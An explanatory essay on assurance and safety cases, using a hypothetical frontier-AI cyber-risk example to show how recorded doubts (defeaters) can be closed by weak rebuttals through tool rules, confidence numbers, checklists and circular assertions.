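# Weak rebuttals in safety cases: how recorded doubts get closed without being answered

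## What a defeater is and what it means to close one

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Engineers call the same kind of document an assurance case when it concerns security or reliability. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) lists ISO 26262 for road vehicles and EN 50126 for railways among the standards that require a safety case. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have taken up the idea more recently.

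A safety case consists of claims, evidence and reasoning steps. Claims are statements about the system or its surroundings. Evidence includes test results, analyses and records. A reasoning step explains why a piece of evidence supports a claim, or why several smaller claims together support a larger one. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, compare this to a trial, where fingerprints and witnesses are the evidence and the attorney's argument connects them to the defendant's guilt.

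An example from AI shows how the pieces fit. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, took a template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and worked out part of it in more detail. All the specifics are hypothetical. One claim in their sketch is that it takes at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take the AI system offline. Three smaller claims support it:

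- Incident monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top-level safety claim becoming false.

These don't yet establish a total of seven days, because time could pass between activities. So Barrett and colleagues add a side-claim (a condition the reasoning step depends on) that the activities follow one another without delay. The total is then exactly seven days (one plus five plus one), which leaves no slack.

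### Why safety cases record doubts

People who write a safety case are usually arguing for a system that they or their employer built. This exposes even honest writers to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that fits what they already believe and to interpret it as support for those beliefs. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a developer who tests a model's hacking ability on tasks that happen not to bring it out.

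The standard cautionary example is the Nimrod, a military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, with fatalities. The official inquiry, which Diemert and colleagues quote, found that every organisation involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. They thought they were documenting what they already knew, and the safety case became "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise".

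One remedy is to have people argue against the safety case and record their doubts. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, explain how to do this in Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases. A recorded doubt is called a defeater, and it gives a reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a reasoning step in the case may fail. It can start as a vague feeling that something is missing. Investigation then turns it into a specific counter-claim, with a small argument (a subcase) for or against it. Bloomfield and colleagues compare defeaters to scientists' attempts to falsify a theory, and they want developers to raise them deliberately rather than wait for a critic. The written record also helps later reviewers, who may well have the same doubt.

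In the monitoring example, Barrett and colleagues set a defeater, D1, against the evidence for the one-day detection claim. D1 is essentially that past novel attacks stayed undetected for weeks. They think D1 would quite likely hold up under investigation, because attackers have sometimes exploited vulnerabilities unnoticed for long periods and work hard to evade monitoring. D1 targets one item near the bottom of the argument, but it would also weaken the claims that rest on that item. If detection took three weeks, the seven days would become 27, even with everything else on schedule.

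Writing doubts down doesn't cure confirmation bias by itself. Diemert and colleagues point out that a list of doubts replaces the question of whether the smaller claims support the larger one with the question of whether the list is complete. Even the doubts on the list may not have been answered properly. The team whose case is being challenged typically writes the answers, so the bias that the list was meant to counter can affect them too.

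### Three kinds of defeater

The classification comes from the study of defeasible reasoning, which gives good grounds for a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Goodenough and colleagues write the pattern as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim, and the letters after "unless" are the defeaters. The list ends in dots because nobody can list all the exceptions.

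Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, applies all three kinds of defeater to a single argument. The claim is that a software system is acceptably reliable, which he defines as a probability of failure on demand below 0.001, with 99% statistical certainty. The evidence is that static analysis tools, which inspect the code without running it, found no coding errors of the sort they can detect.

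- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim. In this argument it is that the code does contain detectable errors, so the system isn't reliable.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. The analysis may have overlooked errors because the tools miss some, because someone used the tools incorrectly, because a human reviewer waved a real error through, or because part of the code never went into the analysis.
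- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the evidence to the claim. The analysis may be flawless and the system still unreliable, since static analysis doesn't find timing errors or mistakes in the specification.

D1 is an undermining defeater because Barrett and colleagues aim it at the evidence. The same history could also serve as a rebutting defeater, aimed at the claim. If such attacks do stay hidden for weeks under this monitoring, then the claim that it catches every one within a day is false. Which one the defeater attacks affects what would count as an answer. A better test of the monitoring might repair the evidence, but the claim holds only if this monitoring catches what earlier monitoring missed.

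The terms "rebutting defeater" and "rebuttal" are easy to confuse. A rebutting defeater is a doubt, while a rebuttal is an answer someone offers as grounds for closing a doubt of any kind. For example, a developer who answers D1 is offering a rebuttal to an undermining defeater.

### What closing a defeater can mean

Closing a defeater means changing its recorded status so that it no longer counts against the case. There are three ways to close one, called dispositions: refuting the doubt by showing it is false, changing the system or the argument so that the doubt no longer applies, or accepting the doubt as a residual risk and giving reasons.

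Goodenough gives a similar list in more practical terms, for when evidence contradicts a claim. A team can fix the system, restrict the claim (for instance by excluding certain conditions of use), show that the reported failure wasn't really a failure, or accept less confidence. For D1, the developer might build faster monitoring, or claim detection within a month instead of a day and give up the seven-day limit. It might also show that the old attacks stayed hidden for a reason that no longer holds, or deploy the system knowing that an attack could run for weeks. Goodenough also allows for new evidence to "uneliminate" a defeater that the team had eliminated.

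The methods differ in what they call these outcomes and how finely they separate them. Eliminative argumentation, which builds confidence in a claim by eliminating reasons to doubt it, has its own terms and markers. So does Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a graphical notation for safety cases invented by Tim Kelly. GSN now has a "dialectic extension" for drawing challenges to an argument.

| Status word or mark | Method | What it means | Does the doubt still count against the case? |
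| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuted | Assurance 2.0 | A subcase shows the doubt to be false | No |
| Sustained | Assurance 2.0 | A subcase shows the doubt to be true | Yes, until someone changes the case or the system, or accepts the risk |
| Addressed | Assurance 2.0 | The doubt was true, and a change has since overcome it | No |
| Residual risk | Assurance 2.0 | The doubt stands and someone has accepted it, with a justification | No |
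| Resolved | Eliminative argumentation | The authors have eliminated the doubt or made it small enough to accept | No |
| "OK" | Eliminative argumentation | The authors accept this evidence without further doubt | No |
| "Res" | Eliminative argumentation | The doubt stands and the authors accept it | It adds to the overall residual doubt |
| "UNA" | Eliminative argumentation | The evidence that should answer the doubt is not available | Yes |
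| Large X | GSN dialectic extension | This goal or link stands refuted | Yes, and practitioners judge how far the damage spreads |

In Assurance 2.0, a refuted defeater is "retired", meaning it stays in the document as commentary but plays no further part in the argument. A defeater that nobody has refuted or explicitly accepted as a residual risk is "active". A case is "open" if it has active defeaters or unfinished parts, and "closed" otherwise. A case therefore can't be finished until its defeaters are closed, since one uninvestigated doubt is enough to keep the top claim unsupported.

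Bloomfield and colleagues use "addressed" for a defeater that was right, and ask for a written account of the original problem and how the team solved it. They concede that this account may be hard to follow once the surrounding argument has changed, and suggest the alternative of turning the old subcase into a refutation that fits the revised case. That is reasonable, but "refuted" can then mean either that the defeater was a false alarm or that it found a real flaw that someone fixed, and readers can tell which only from the accompanying text.

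Diemert and colleagues explain in a footnote that eliminating a doubt completely is often impossible, so in eliminative argumentation they call a doubt "resolved" when the case's authors no longer think it significant enough to challenge the case. Their introductory example is a forecast of snow in Vancouver. One doubt is that there won't be enough moisture, and the answer is a storm over the Pacific. But the wind might change, or the storm might not arrive. Further evidence answers both of these doubts, but in each case leaves a smaller doubt about that evidence, which is marked "Res". Another doubt, that it won't be cold enough, is answered by evidence that the authors simply accept, which is marked "OK". The diagram shows where the argument stopped with a doubt remaining, but it may not show why, because this approach lets authors mark a doubt as residual without further argument. Assurance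 2.0 requires a justification at that point.

The GSN extension leaves the most to its users. A reviewer draws a challenge as a special arrow to a box in the diagram or to a link between boxes. Bloomfield and colleagues, who quote the GSN standard but prefer their own method, Assurance 2.0, say GSN has no equivalent of that method's "unsupported" for a claim still in dispute. According to the standard, the wider effect of a successful challenge is "a matter for expert judgement", and practitioners will more likely rework the argument at that point. They also choose whether challenges stay in the finished document, so a team could follow the notation correctly and still hand over a diagram that shows none of the doubts it recorded.

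### Weak closure

Closure is weak when a defeater's status changes although the reason for doubt is as strong as before.

Suppose someone answers D1 by saying that the monitoring team is experienced and draws on several sources of threat intelligence, and then marks D1 as refuted. Both statements may be true, but they don't explain why earlier attacks stayed hidden for weeks or why the next one wouldn't. A reader who was worried by D1 still has the same reasons to worry. In Assurance 2.0 terms, however, the defeater is retired, and if it was the last active one in an otherwise complete case, the case is now closed.

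Weak closure is a fault in the argument, but the system may still be safe. The monitoring might catch every novel attack within a day, in which case D1 was wrong and the developer merely failed to show it. A rebuttal can also remove only part of a doubt. Good evidence that monitoring catches most novel attacks within a day would make D1 less alarming, but it wouldn't justify marking D1 as refuted, since the claim is about all novel attacks.

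A team can also leave a doubt unanswered by never recording it. *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments* argues that a team should identify the deficits in its argument and deal with them, not hide them to make the case look better. A reviewer who knows something about cyberattacks may think of D1 and raise it if it is missing from the document, but has some reason to move on if it is marked as refuted, because somebody has apparently dealt with it already. One advantage of weak closure is that later readers can still find both the doubt and the poor answer, provided the team kept them.

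Open acceptance is harder to distinguish from weak closure, because it also changes the defeater's status while leaving the reason for doubt as strong as before. The difference is in what a reader learns. If the developer accepts D1 as a residual risk, an executive deciding whether to deploy can read that a novel attack may go unnoticed for weeks, that the developer knows this, and why it considers the risk tolerable. She may find those reasons poor and refuse to deploy. If the developer instead marks D1 as refuted because the team is experienced, she sees a doubt that has apparently turned out to be false, and nothing prompts her to ask how long an attack might go unnoticed.

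## Why a weak rebuttal looks the same as a strong one

Clarissa/ASCE, a software tool for Assurance 2.0, uses the connections between parts of the argument to work out which claims in a safety case stand and which are still in dispute. It doesn't assess whether the text in those parts is convincing, so a poor answer to D1 can lead to the same result at the top of the case as a good one. Numerical confidence scores don't fix this, because someone still has to decide what number a rebuttal deserves. People can tell the two answers apart by reading them, but they often rely on summaries and status labels that omit the answers.

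### How the tool evaluates a case

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises by form alone, and sound if its premises are also true. For example, this argument is valid but not sound, because its first premise is false: "Every monitoring team catches every attack within a day; we have a monitoring team; so we catch every attack within a day."

Bloomfield and colleagues apply the same distinction to safety cases. A case is valid if the support for every claim ends in evidence, assumptions or accepted risks. It is sound if it is valid and its written justifications give good reasons for belief. The tool checks validity, and people judge soundness.

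Each claim gets one of three values: true, false or unsupported. "Unsupported" covers both a claim that nobody has finished arguing for and a claim under challenge. The values start at the bottom of the argument and move up by these rules:

- A claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported, unless its author designates it as an assumption. An assumption is true.
- Evidence makes the claim directly above it true as long as the evidence is present. That claim only describes the evidence, for example "the testers launched 40 attacks".
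- A larger claim is true if all the smaller claims and any side-claim beneath it are true. Otherwise it is unsupported.
- A defeater that comes out false has no effect on the case. One that comes out true or unsupported makes the claim it challenges unsupported, however much other support that claim has.
- A defeater that someone has accepted as a residual risk comes out false.

In the last rule, the value "false" stops the doubt from blocking the case. It doesn't mean that the doubt was mistaken.

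Bloomfield and colleagues require a written justification for every assumption, residual risk and reasoning step, but the calculation doesn't use any of them. The strength of evidence does count when an argument moves from what the evidence is ("the testers launched 40 attacks") to what it means ("the monitoring catches novel attacks"). The author is supposed to assess how strongly the evidence favours that claim over its opposite, and weak evidence leaves the claim unsupported. But the tool accepts the author's assessment unless somebody objects.

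### D1 with two different answers

D1 illustrates what happens to a weak rebuttal under these rules. The answers below are invented. Suppose the developer words D1 as "the evidence for one-day detection is unreliable, because past novel attacks stayed undetected for weeks".

Until someone investigates D1, it has nothing beneath it, so it is unsupported. This makes the one-day detection claim unsupported, even though the evidence for that claim is present. The seven-day claim needs all three of its smaller claims, so it and everything above it become unsupported too, up to the claim that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

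To refute D1, the developer has to make it evaluate as false. Assurance 2.0 has a node for this called an exact defeater, which asserts the opposite of the node it points to, so if the exact defeater is true, its target is false. An ordinary defeater wouldn't be enough, because it could only make D1 unsupported, and an unsupported D1 still blocks the case. The developer therefore adds the exact defeater "the evidence for one-day detection is reliable despite that history". The developer selects an option to declare that this is the opposite of D1, and the tool doesn't check whether it is.

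The exact defeater now needs its own support. One developer writes "our monitoring team is experienced and would recognise a novel attack" underneath it and marks the sentence as an assumption, so it counts as true. The exact defeater then counts as true and D1 as false, so the detection claim returns to the value it had without D1.

Another developer hires outside specialists to launch 40 unannounced attacks of kinds that the monitoring team hasn't seen. The team detects every one within a day. The developer records the results and argues that these attacks were as well hidden as the historical ones that went unnoticed for weeks. This argument also makes the exact defeater true and D1 false.

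| | D1 open | One-line assumption | Test with 40 attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What supports the exact defeater | There is no exact defeater yet | A sentence about the team's experience | Test results and an argument about what they mean |
| Exact defeater | – | True | True |
| D1 | Unsupported | False | False |
| Detection within one day | Unsupported | True | True |
| Detection and shutdown within seven days | Unsupported | True | True |
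| Top-level safety claim, if nothing else is open | Unsupported | True | True |

The test is imperfect too. Even if the 40 attacks were a random sample of future novel attacks, a team that misses about 7% of such attacks would have a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 40. But the test supports the claim much better than a sentence about experience does, and both rebuttals are recorded as "true".

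The two diagrams look different when expanded, since the test has several boxes beneath the exact defeater and the assumption has one. But boxes are easy to add. The first developer could split the assumption into three, saying that the team has ten years of experience, holds the right certifications and subscribes to several threat feeds. The result would look more thorough but still wouldn't explain why earlier attacks went unnoticed.

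Bloomfield and colleagues suggest placing an exact defeater above an assumption to try out an unfinished case, and they call assumptions used this way temporary. A team waiting for test results, for instance, might want to know whether anything else stands in the way of the top claim. This becomes a problem if the assumption stays there after the exploration is over, because the calculation gives it the same value in a draft and in a finished case.

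The rules are cautious in letting an unexplained doubt block the top claim, but they also let an unexplained answer unblock it just as easily if its author calls the answer an assumption. A team under pressure to finish has an obvious reason to do this.

All of this follows the published rules. When Bloomfield and colleagues described them in May 2024, the Clarissa tool couldn't yet do refutational reasoning, which means working out that a claim or defeater is false. *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby's web page about the method, lists tools for logical assessment, defeaters and residual doubts among Clarissa's features, but this doesn't settle whether it can now do refutational reasoning. The 2024 version let users mark a defeater as addressed, and then treated the defeater and everything beneath it as a comment. Marking D1 that way takes even less argument than writing a one-line assumption.

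More automation might catch some bad answers. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Clarissa can use a language model to translate claims into logic, then check whether the claims are consistent and whether anything is missing. Those checks could expose a rebuttal that contradicts another part of the case, but they are less likely to expose the sentence about the experienced team, because it doesn't contradict anything.

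### Counting closed doubts

Numbers might separate weak rebuttals from strong ones better, since they allow for degrees. The simplest number used with defeaters is a count of the doubts eliminated, *i* out of *n*. fortiss' *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases* describes a version of this in the modelling tool AutoFOCUS, where each goal in the diagram carries a pair of numbers. A goal marked 15/29 has 29 recorded defeaters, of which the team has ruled out 15.

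If D1 is one of the remaining 14, closing it raises the count from 15/29 to 16/29, whether the rebuttal is the one-line assumption or the test with 40 attacks. The count also gives a trivial doubt as much weight as a serious one. In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a dissertation on how to assess confidence in safety cases, Diemert (2026) asks for a way to say that one defeater matters more than another, separately from how likely each is to be true.

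Treating the count as a score creates bad incentives. If a team has closed 15 of 29 doubts (52%), it can add ten easy ones, close them all, and reach 25 of 39 (64%) without addressing any of the hard ones. A more conscientious team that starts from the same place, finds six serious new doubts and leaves them open drops to 15 of 35 (43%). The count is a poor measure of safety, though it is still useful for planning because it shows how many doubts remain.

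### Where the confidence figures come from

Other methods assign a probability to each part of the argument and combine them. Barrett and colleagues do this for the seven-day claim, using numbers they made up for illustration. The calculation has seven inputs. Each of the three smaller claims gets two: how probable the claim is given its evidence, and how far the evidence can be trusted. The seventh is the confidence in the side-claim that connects them. Their "product" method multiplies all seven:

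0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

The first number, 0.6, is the probability that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day, given the evidence. To show the effect of refuting D1, Barrett and colleagues change it to 0.85 and leave the rest alone:

0.85 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.25

Confidence in the seven-day claim therefore rises from 0.17 to 0.25. The whole increase comes from replacing 0.6 with 0.85, and the calculation doesn't derive 0.85 from the content of a rebuttal. Entering 0.7 instead would give 0.20, and entering 0.95 would give 0.28. A developer who closed D1 with the sentence about the experienced team could also enter 0.85 and get 0.25.

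Barrett and colleagues label 0.85 as hypothetical and want the figure for deciding which defeater to investigate first. A guess is reasonable for that purpose because the investigation hasn't happened yet. The 0.25 doesn't measure how well someone had answered D1.

The result also depends on the formula. Barrett and colleagues also use a more pessimistic "sum of doubts" method, which adds up the doubt in every input and subtracts the total from one. With the inputs above, the doubts total 1.5 with D1 and 1.25 without it. Both totals are greater than one, so the method gives a confidence of zero either way. Even an excellent answer to D1 would leave the confidence at zero until other parts of the argument improved.

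Barrett and colleagues call the 0.17 a baseline with no defeaters, meaning the confidence before anyone considered D1. Raising D1 and then refuting it increases confidence to 0.25, which leaves the developer more confident than if nobody had thought of D1. Elsewhere in the paper, they say they are undecided whether this is right and leave the question for further research. Refuting a defeater might only restore the original confidence, in which case the figure should return to 0.17.

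Diemert describes three views of how doubts affect a claim. On the eliminative view, resolving a doubt adds support for the claim. On the deductive view, it can only restore the support that the doubt took away. On the strict view, any unresolved doubt defeats the claim, regardless of other support. The 0.17 would stay the same under the deductive view but could rise under the eliminative view. Diemert warns that the eliminative view, taken to its limit, allows full belief in a claim that has no direct support.

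On the eliminative view, even a bad answer to a doubt raises confidence above where it was before the doubt was recorded. That increase can be reasonable when the answer is good. If 40 realistic attacks fail to get past the monitoring, the developer has learned something new about the monitoring and should be more confident in it. But the increase comes from the test results, which the developer could enter directly as evidence for the detection claim. The sentence about the team's experience brings no comparable result, so closing D1 with it shouldn't raise confidence above where it started.

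### Can better formulas help?

A method can preserve some of the difference between weak and strong rebuttals by calculating belief in a doubt from the quality of its rebuttal. Diemert gives an example about adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed automatically. The top claim is that the cruise control, while switched off, doesn't make the car less safe. One doubt is that a hardware interlock could fail, letting the system control the car anyway. The rebuttal is a failure analysis that finds this highly unlikely, and Diemert gives the analysis a belief of 0.60. The calculated belief is then 0.20 in the doubt and 0.67 in the top claim.

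So the doubt still lowers the result in proportion to how weak its answer is. But Diemert's method also lets users mark a defeater as defeated, which sets belief in it to zero. Marking the interlock doubt this way, with every other input unchanged, would raise belief in the top claim from 0.67 to about 0.75. Diemert intends the mark for doubts with a suitably strong counter-argument, but the user again decides whether an argument is strong enough, and the mark has the same effect if the user is wrong.

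Diemert and Weber (2025) designed Certus, a small programming language for confidence in safety cases, to make such judgements easier to express and inspect. Instead of choosing an exact probability, users describe their confidence in words such as "low" or "very high", which the language represents as ranges with blurred edges. Users also write expressions that define how confidence in a claim depends on whatever lies beneath it in the argument.

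Because users could write expressions that make no sense, Certus checks them against 12 rules for handling defeaters before it calculates anything. Diemert's dissertation lists 11 requirements of this kind, after dropping one as redundant. Most of them concern the direction in which belief should move:

- Adding a credible defeater lowers belief in the claim it challenges.
- Greater belief in a rebuttal lowers belief in the defeater, or leaves it unchanged, but never raises it.
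- A claim can reach maximum belief only if every defeater against it is resolved.

These checks would catch a user who accidentally wrote an expression in which a damaging doubt made the system look safer. They don't test whether the user's confidence in a rebuttal is justified. A developer who enters "very high" for the statement about the experienced team can pass them all, because belief in D1 then falls, as it should when a rebuttal deserves that confidence.

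Certus can limit the damage. In an example, Diemert and Weber use an operator that never lets a claim gain more than "high" confidence from the resolution of a single defeater, however thoroughly someone has resolved it. They reason that answering doubts can raise confidence in a claim only so far without other support. The precaution is sensible but optional. Certus also allows "shorting", where a user assigns confidence directly to a claim and the calculation ignores the argument beneath it. Diemert and Weber discourage this, though they say it can be practical in large cases. Shorting could hide a weak rebuttal, since the rebuttal would no longer affect the result.

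Herd, Kelly and colleagues instead use subjective logic, which keeps belief, disbelief and uncertainty separate, so that a lack of good information doesn't have to look like evidence for or against a claim. An honest author could then record that the one-line answer to D1 leaves mostly uncertainty. The method still needs the author to be honest, or someone else to supply the number.

It is also unclear how far to trust the results of these calculations. Diemert and Weber, citing a 2017 investigation by Graydon and Holloway, complain of a lack of case studies and controlled experiments showing that quantitative methods give trustworthy answers. Practitioners seem to share the worry. Diemert interviewed 19 people who prepare safety cases and similar documents. Many knew about quantitative methods, but few had used them on real systems. They doubted the results, found them hard to explain, and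 thought that reducing confidence to a number threw away information. Nineteen interviews can't establish how common these opinions are, but they suggest that most of the weak rebuttals accepted today are missed by human reviewers rather than by formulas.

### What readers see

A reader may not see the rebuttals at all. Adelard, the company behind ASCE, lists options in version 5.1 for hiding all defeaters or only the addressed ones. Bloomfield and colleagues give two reasons for such options. Old defeaters clutter the diagram, and some people think evaluators should review a finished argument independently of its developers. They quote a colleague who says that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". But hiding the defeaters also hides the record that helps later reviewers, and the reader can then see neither the sentence about the experienced team nor the test with 40 attacks.

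When the defeaters are visible, a reviewer still has to open D1 and think about its answer. All 19 of Diemert's interviewees named review as a way of gaining confidence. Reviewers often use checklists, drawn from standards, company practice and their own experience, to confirm that a case addresses the necessary topics. Checklists work well for finding missing topics, but if an item is "delayed detection of novel attacks", the reviewer will tick it whether D1's answer is good or bad.

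Barrett and colleagues' own checklist for cyber risk has the same limitation in places. Two of its questions are whether the developer has considered the diversity of potential attackers and whether it has acknowledged that some risks are inherently unpredictable. A developer could truthfully answer yes to both having done very little about either. Other questions are harder to satisfy with a token effort. One suggests comparing the evaluation methods with independent baselines, which produces results a reviewer can examine.

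The notation can add to the impression of rigour. Some of Diemert's interviewees worried that people who draw structured arguments concentrate on getting the notation right at the expense of saying something clear. A one-line rebuttal can have the right shape, connect to the right node and leave no part of the diagram unfinished, and a reviewer who is mostly checking the notation will then find nothing wrong with it.

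Wording can also influence people who understand what they read. Barrett and colleagues cite medical research in which patients were more willing to accept a drug when they heard that 90% of people have no side effects than when they heard that 10% do. "Refuted" is even more favourable than the 90% figure because it doesn't indicate how much doubt remains. The comparison is imperfect because the patients were given the same fact in two wordings, whereas a safety reviewer can open the rebuttal and look for the facts behind the label. A cybersecurity specialist who did this would probably notice quickly that the team's experience doesn't explain the earlier delays.

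Executives are more likely to mistake a weak rebuttal for a strong one. Barrett and colleagues expect many of the people who decide on deployment to have limited technical background, and recommend giving them a visual summary that covers at least the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the overall confidence. This is a reasonable way to brief a busy person, but it means someone else has already judged the answer to D1, and the executive sees only how that judgment affected a few general ratings.

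Barrett and colleagues also reproduce a template, suggested by Bloomfield and Rushby, for evaluators to explain their judgement about the case. It includes the phrases "I have actively explored doubts" and "I have considered and addressed biases and fallacies", with space for details after each. A good evaluator could use that space to explain why the answer to D1 was or wasn't convincing, but a hurried one could leave the phrases almost as they are. The executive would then have a signed assurance that someone had explored the doubts, without learning that a single sentence had closed the most worrying one.

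### The case for leaving soundness to people

Bloomfield and colleagues know that their tool doesn't measure the quality of an argument. They separate validity from soundness because they regard soundness as a matter for human judgement. Developers are supposed to make sure that every written justification is good, and evaluators are supposed to confirm it. A finished case also has to be "indefeasibly sound", which means that the people judging it are so sure of its soundness that no credible new information would change their minds. The sentence about the experienced team falls far short of that standard, so a case that depends on it isn't finished, whatever value the tool gives to the top claim.

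The same standard applies to their confidence figures. They want these calculated only for cases that people have already judged sound, so a high number shouldn't make up for a bad argument. This is better than treating the number as a test of the argument, but it relies even more on the initial human judgement.

They also let a reviewer challenge a bad justification. A reviewer who finds the answer to D1 unconvincing can attach a new defeater to the reasoning step beneath the exact defeater, such as "experience doesn't explain why earlier attacks went unnoticed". The exact defeater and D1 then become unsupported, so D1 blocks the detection claim again and the top claim returns to unsupported. The reviewer can reopen the doubt with one sentence, without proving anything first, and the developer then has to come up with a better answer.

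So the method can deal with a weak rebuttal once somebody objects to it, but it treats the rebuttal as sound if nobody does. Bloomfield and colleagues considered having developers or assessors tick a box on each reasoning step whose justification they accept. They decided instead to treat every step as sound by default and have people attach defeaters where they disagree, because people can explain what is wrong in a defeater but not by leaving a box unticked. This helps when a reviewer disagrees, but when nobody has attached a defeater, the record looks the same whether a reviewer examined the answer to D1 and found it convincing or nobody looked at it.

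An empty box would show that a reviewer still had to check the answer to D1. A tick wouldn't improve a bad answer, though, and people can tick boxes without reading. A team could require a named person to accept each rebuttal and still use defeaters to record objections.

Without such a requirement, the method relies on someone choosing to object. Outside challengers may do so, but in many teams the developer who wrote the answer to D1 knows the most about it. Even without confirmation bias, she has little reason to object, because objecting would make the top claim unsupported again and give her more work, perhaps a few days before release.

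## Closing a doubt by assertion

A developer closes a doubt by assertion when the rebuttal gives no reason independent of the claim being challenged. A reason is independent if someone who doubts the claim could accept the reason first and then use it to reconsider the claim. For example, a person who expects novel attacks to go unnoticed for weeks can still accept that the team caught all 40 unannounced attacks in a test, so the test result is an independent reason. The statement "our monitoring is fast enough" is not, because she would have to give up her doubt before she could accept it.

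Assertions take four forms. The table shows an invented example of each, in answer to D1 (the evidence for one-day detection is unreliable, because past novel attacks stayed undetected for weeks).

| Form | What the developer writes | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restating the claim | "The evidence is reliable, because our monitoring does detect novel attacks within a day." | Any fact other than the claim itself |
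| Turning the doubt into an assumption | "We assume that attackers can no longer hide from monitoring for more than a day." | What has changed since the attacks that did stay hidden |
| Citing a process or document | "See the incident monitoring plan, which the security team approved in March." | What the plan shows about how quickly the team detects novel attacks |
| Answering a narrower or different doubt | "The monitoring flagged all 500 attacks in our library of known techniques within six hours." | Results for unfamiliar attacks, or a reason to expect the same speed for them |

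The last example contains real evidence, but it still answers D1 by assertion. The 500 detections are a good reason to believe that the monitoring catches known attacks, but D1 is about novel attacks, and the developer only asserts that the monitoring will catch those just as well.

A rebuttal can take several of these forms at once. The earlier sentence about the experienced monitoring team was an assumption, and it also answered a different doubt, about whether the staff are competent.

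### Restating the claim

Bloomfield and colleagues warn about a sequence in which nobody adds any information:

1. The developer claims A.
2. A critic adds a defeater claiming not-A.
3. The developer answers with a second defeater claiming not-not-A.

In classical logic, not-not-A is equivalent to A, so the developer is back at the original claim and, as they put it, "we have achieved nothing". Intuitionistic logic is stricter and doesn't allow the step from not-not-A to A, so the developer would end up with a weaker claim than the original.

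An exact defeater asserts the opposite of its target, so it can easily lead to this mistake, but an exact defeater is harmless when something independent supports it. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a newly installed light. The doubt is that the bulb works now but will soon wear out, and the exact defeater is that the bulb has a long life. That claim alone would only contradict the doubt, but they support it with evidence that the bulb is an LED, which a worried person can check without first agreeing that the bulb will last.

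They also accept chains of defeaters in which each raises a different concern, and say that an answer should usually dispute something in the subcase for the doubt. Answering D1 this way means looking at why the earlier attacks stayed hidden. If the attackers had deleted the victims' logs, the developer could show that its own logs go to a separate system that an attacker can't alter. Others could then argue about whether that is true and whether it is enough.

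A vague doubt gives the developer less to answer. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found in *Defeater Cards* that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work", to which the natural reply is that it does. If the critic had written D1 as "unless the monitoring is too slow", it would have been understandable for the developer to answer that it is fast enough.

A restatement in ordinary language can be hard to recognise because the words change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a nineteenth-century example from Whately, in which unlimited freedom of speech benefits the State because it is in the community's interest that everyone can express their views without limit. A safety equivalent might be "novel attacks don't go unnoticed, because our detection capability surfaces previously unseen intrusions in near real time". Putting both halves into plain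 words shows that they make the same claim, which is that new attacks are detected.

### Turning the doubt into an assumption

Labelling a statement as an assumption is more honest than giving a restatement, because the label shows that the author is offering no evidence. Whether the assumption answers D1 depends on its justification. "Security has improved in recent years" does not answer it. "The earlier attackers hid by deleting logs, and ours are out of their reach" is a proper reason, but the developer should then present it as a claim and support it with evidence.

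The disputed point is harder to spot in some assumptions than in the one in the table. One example is "We assume that novel attacks resemble known ones." D1 is worrying because novel attacks may not resemble known ones, but the assumption is easy to miss because it sounds like a modest technical premise that every test needs. Under this assumption, the developer has shown only that monitoring catches novel attacks that resemble known ones, while the higher-level claim still covers all novel attacks.

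### Citing a process or document

A reference to an approved plan implies that the plan answers the doubt. It may, but the reader has to find the answer, and the developer hasn't committed to a specific claim that a critic could dispute.

Citing the plan also skips the step from what the evidence is to what it means. A developer who cites the monitoring plan shows only that the plan exists and that the security team approved it. In one of Bloomfield and colleagues' examples, tests achieve "MC/DC coverage", a measure of how thoroughly they exercise the decisions in a program, and somebody still has to argue from this that the program contains no unreachable code.

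Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a way to judge whether evidence supports a claim: ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. One measure they describe, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not-c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not-c)]

where e is the evidence and c is the claim. Strong evidence gives a clearly positive value, weak evidence gives a value near zero, and evidence against the claim gives a negative value.

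Suppose 95% of companies with fast monitoring and 90% of companies with slow monitoring have an approved monitoring plan. The measure for the plan is 0.05/1.85, or about 0.03, so the plan is almost useless as an answer to D1. In the test with 40 attacks, a team that catches every novel attack is certain to get a perfect result, while a team that misses 7% has a one-in-twenty chance of getting one, so the measure is about 0.90. If the comparison is instead with a team that misses only 1%, the measure falls to about 0.20, because that team would probably catch all 40 too. The test is much better at ruling out poor monitoring than at proving that the monitoring catches everything.

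These numbers are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend asking the question informally. Even without numbers, we can see that companies with slow monitoring also write monitoring plans.

### Answering a narrower or different doubt

Logicians call this *ignoratio elenchi*, which Lander University's *Ignoratio Elenchi* defines as proving a conclusion quite different from the one required. It is the hardest form to notice because the evidence may be excellent. A reviewer who checks the 500 detections will find that they happened, and she will see the problem only if she rereads D1 and notices the word "novel".

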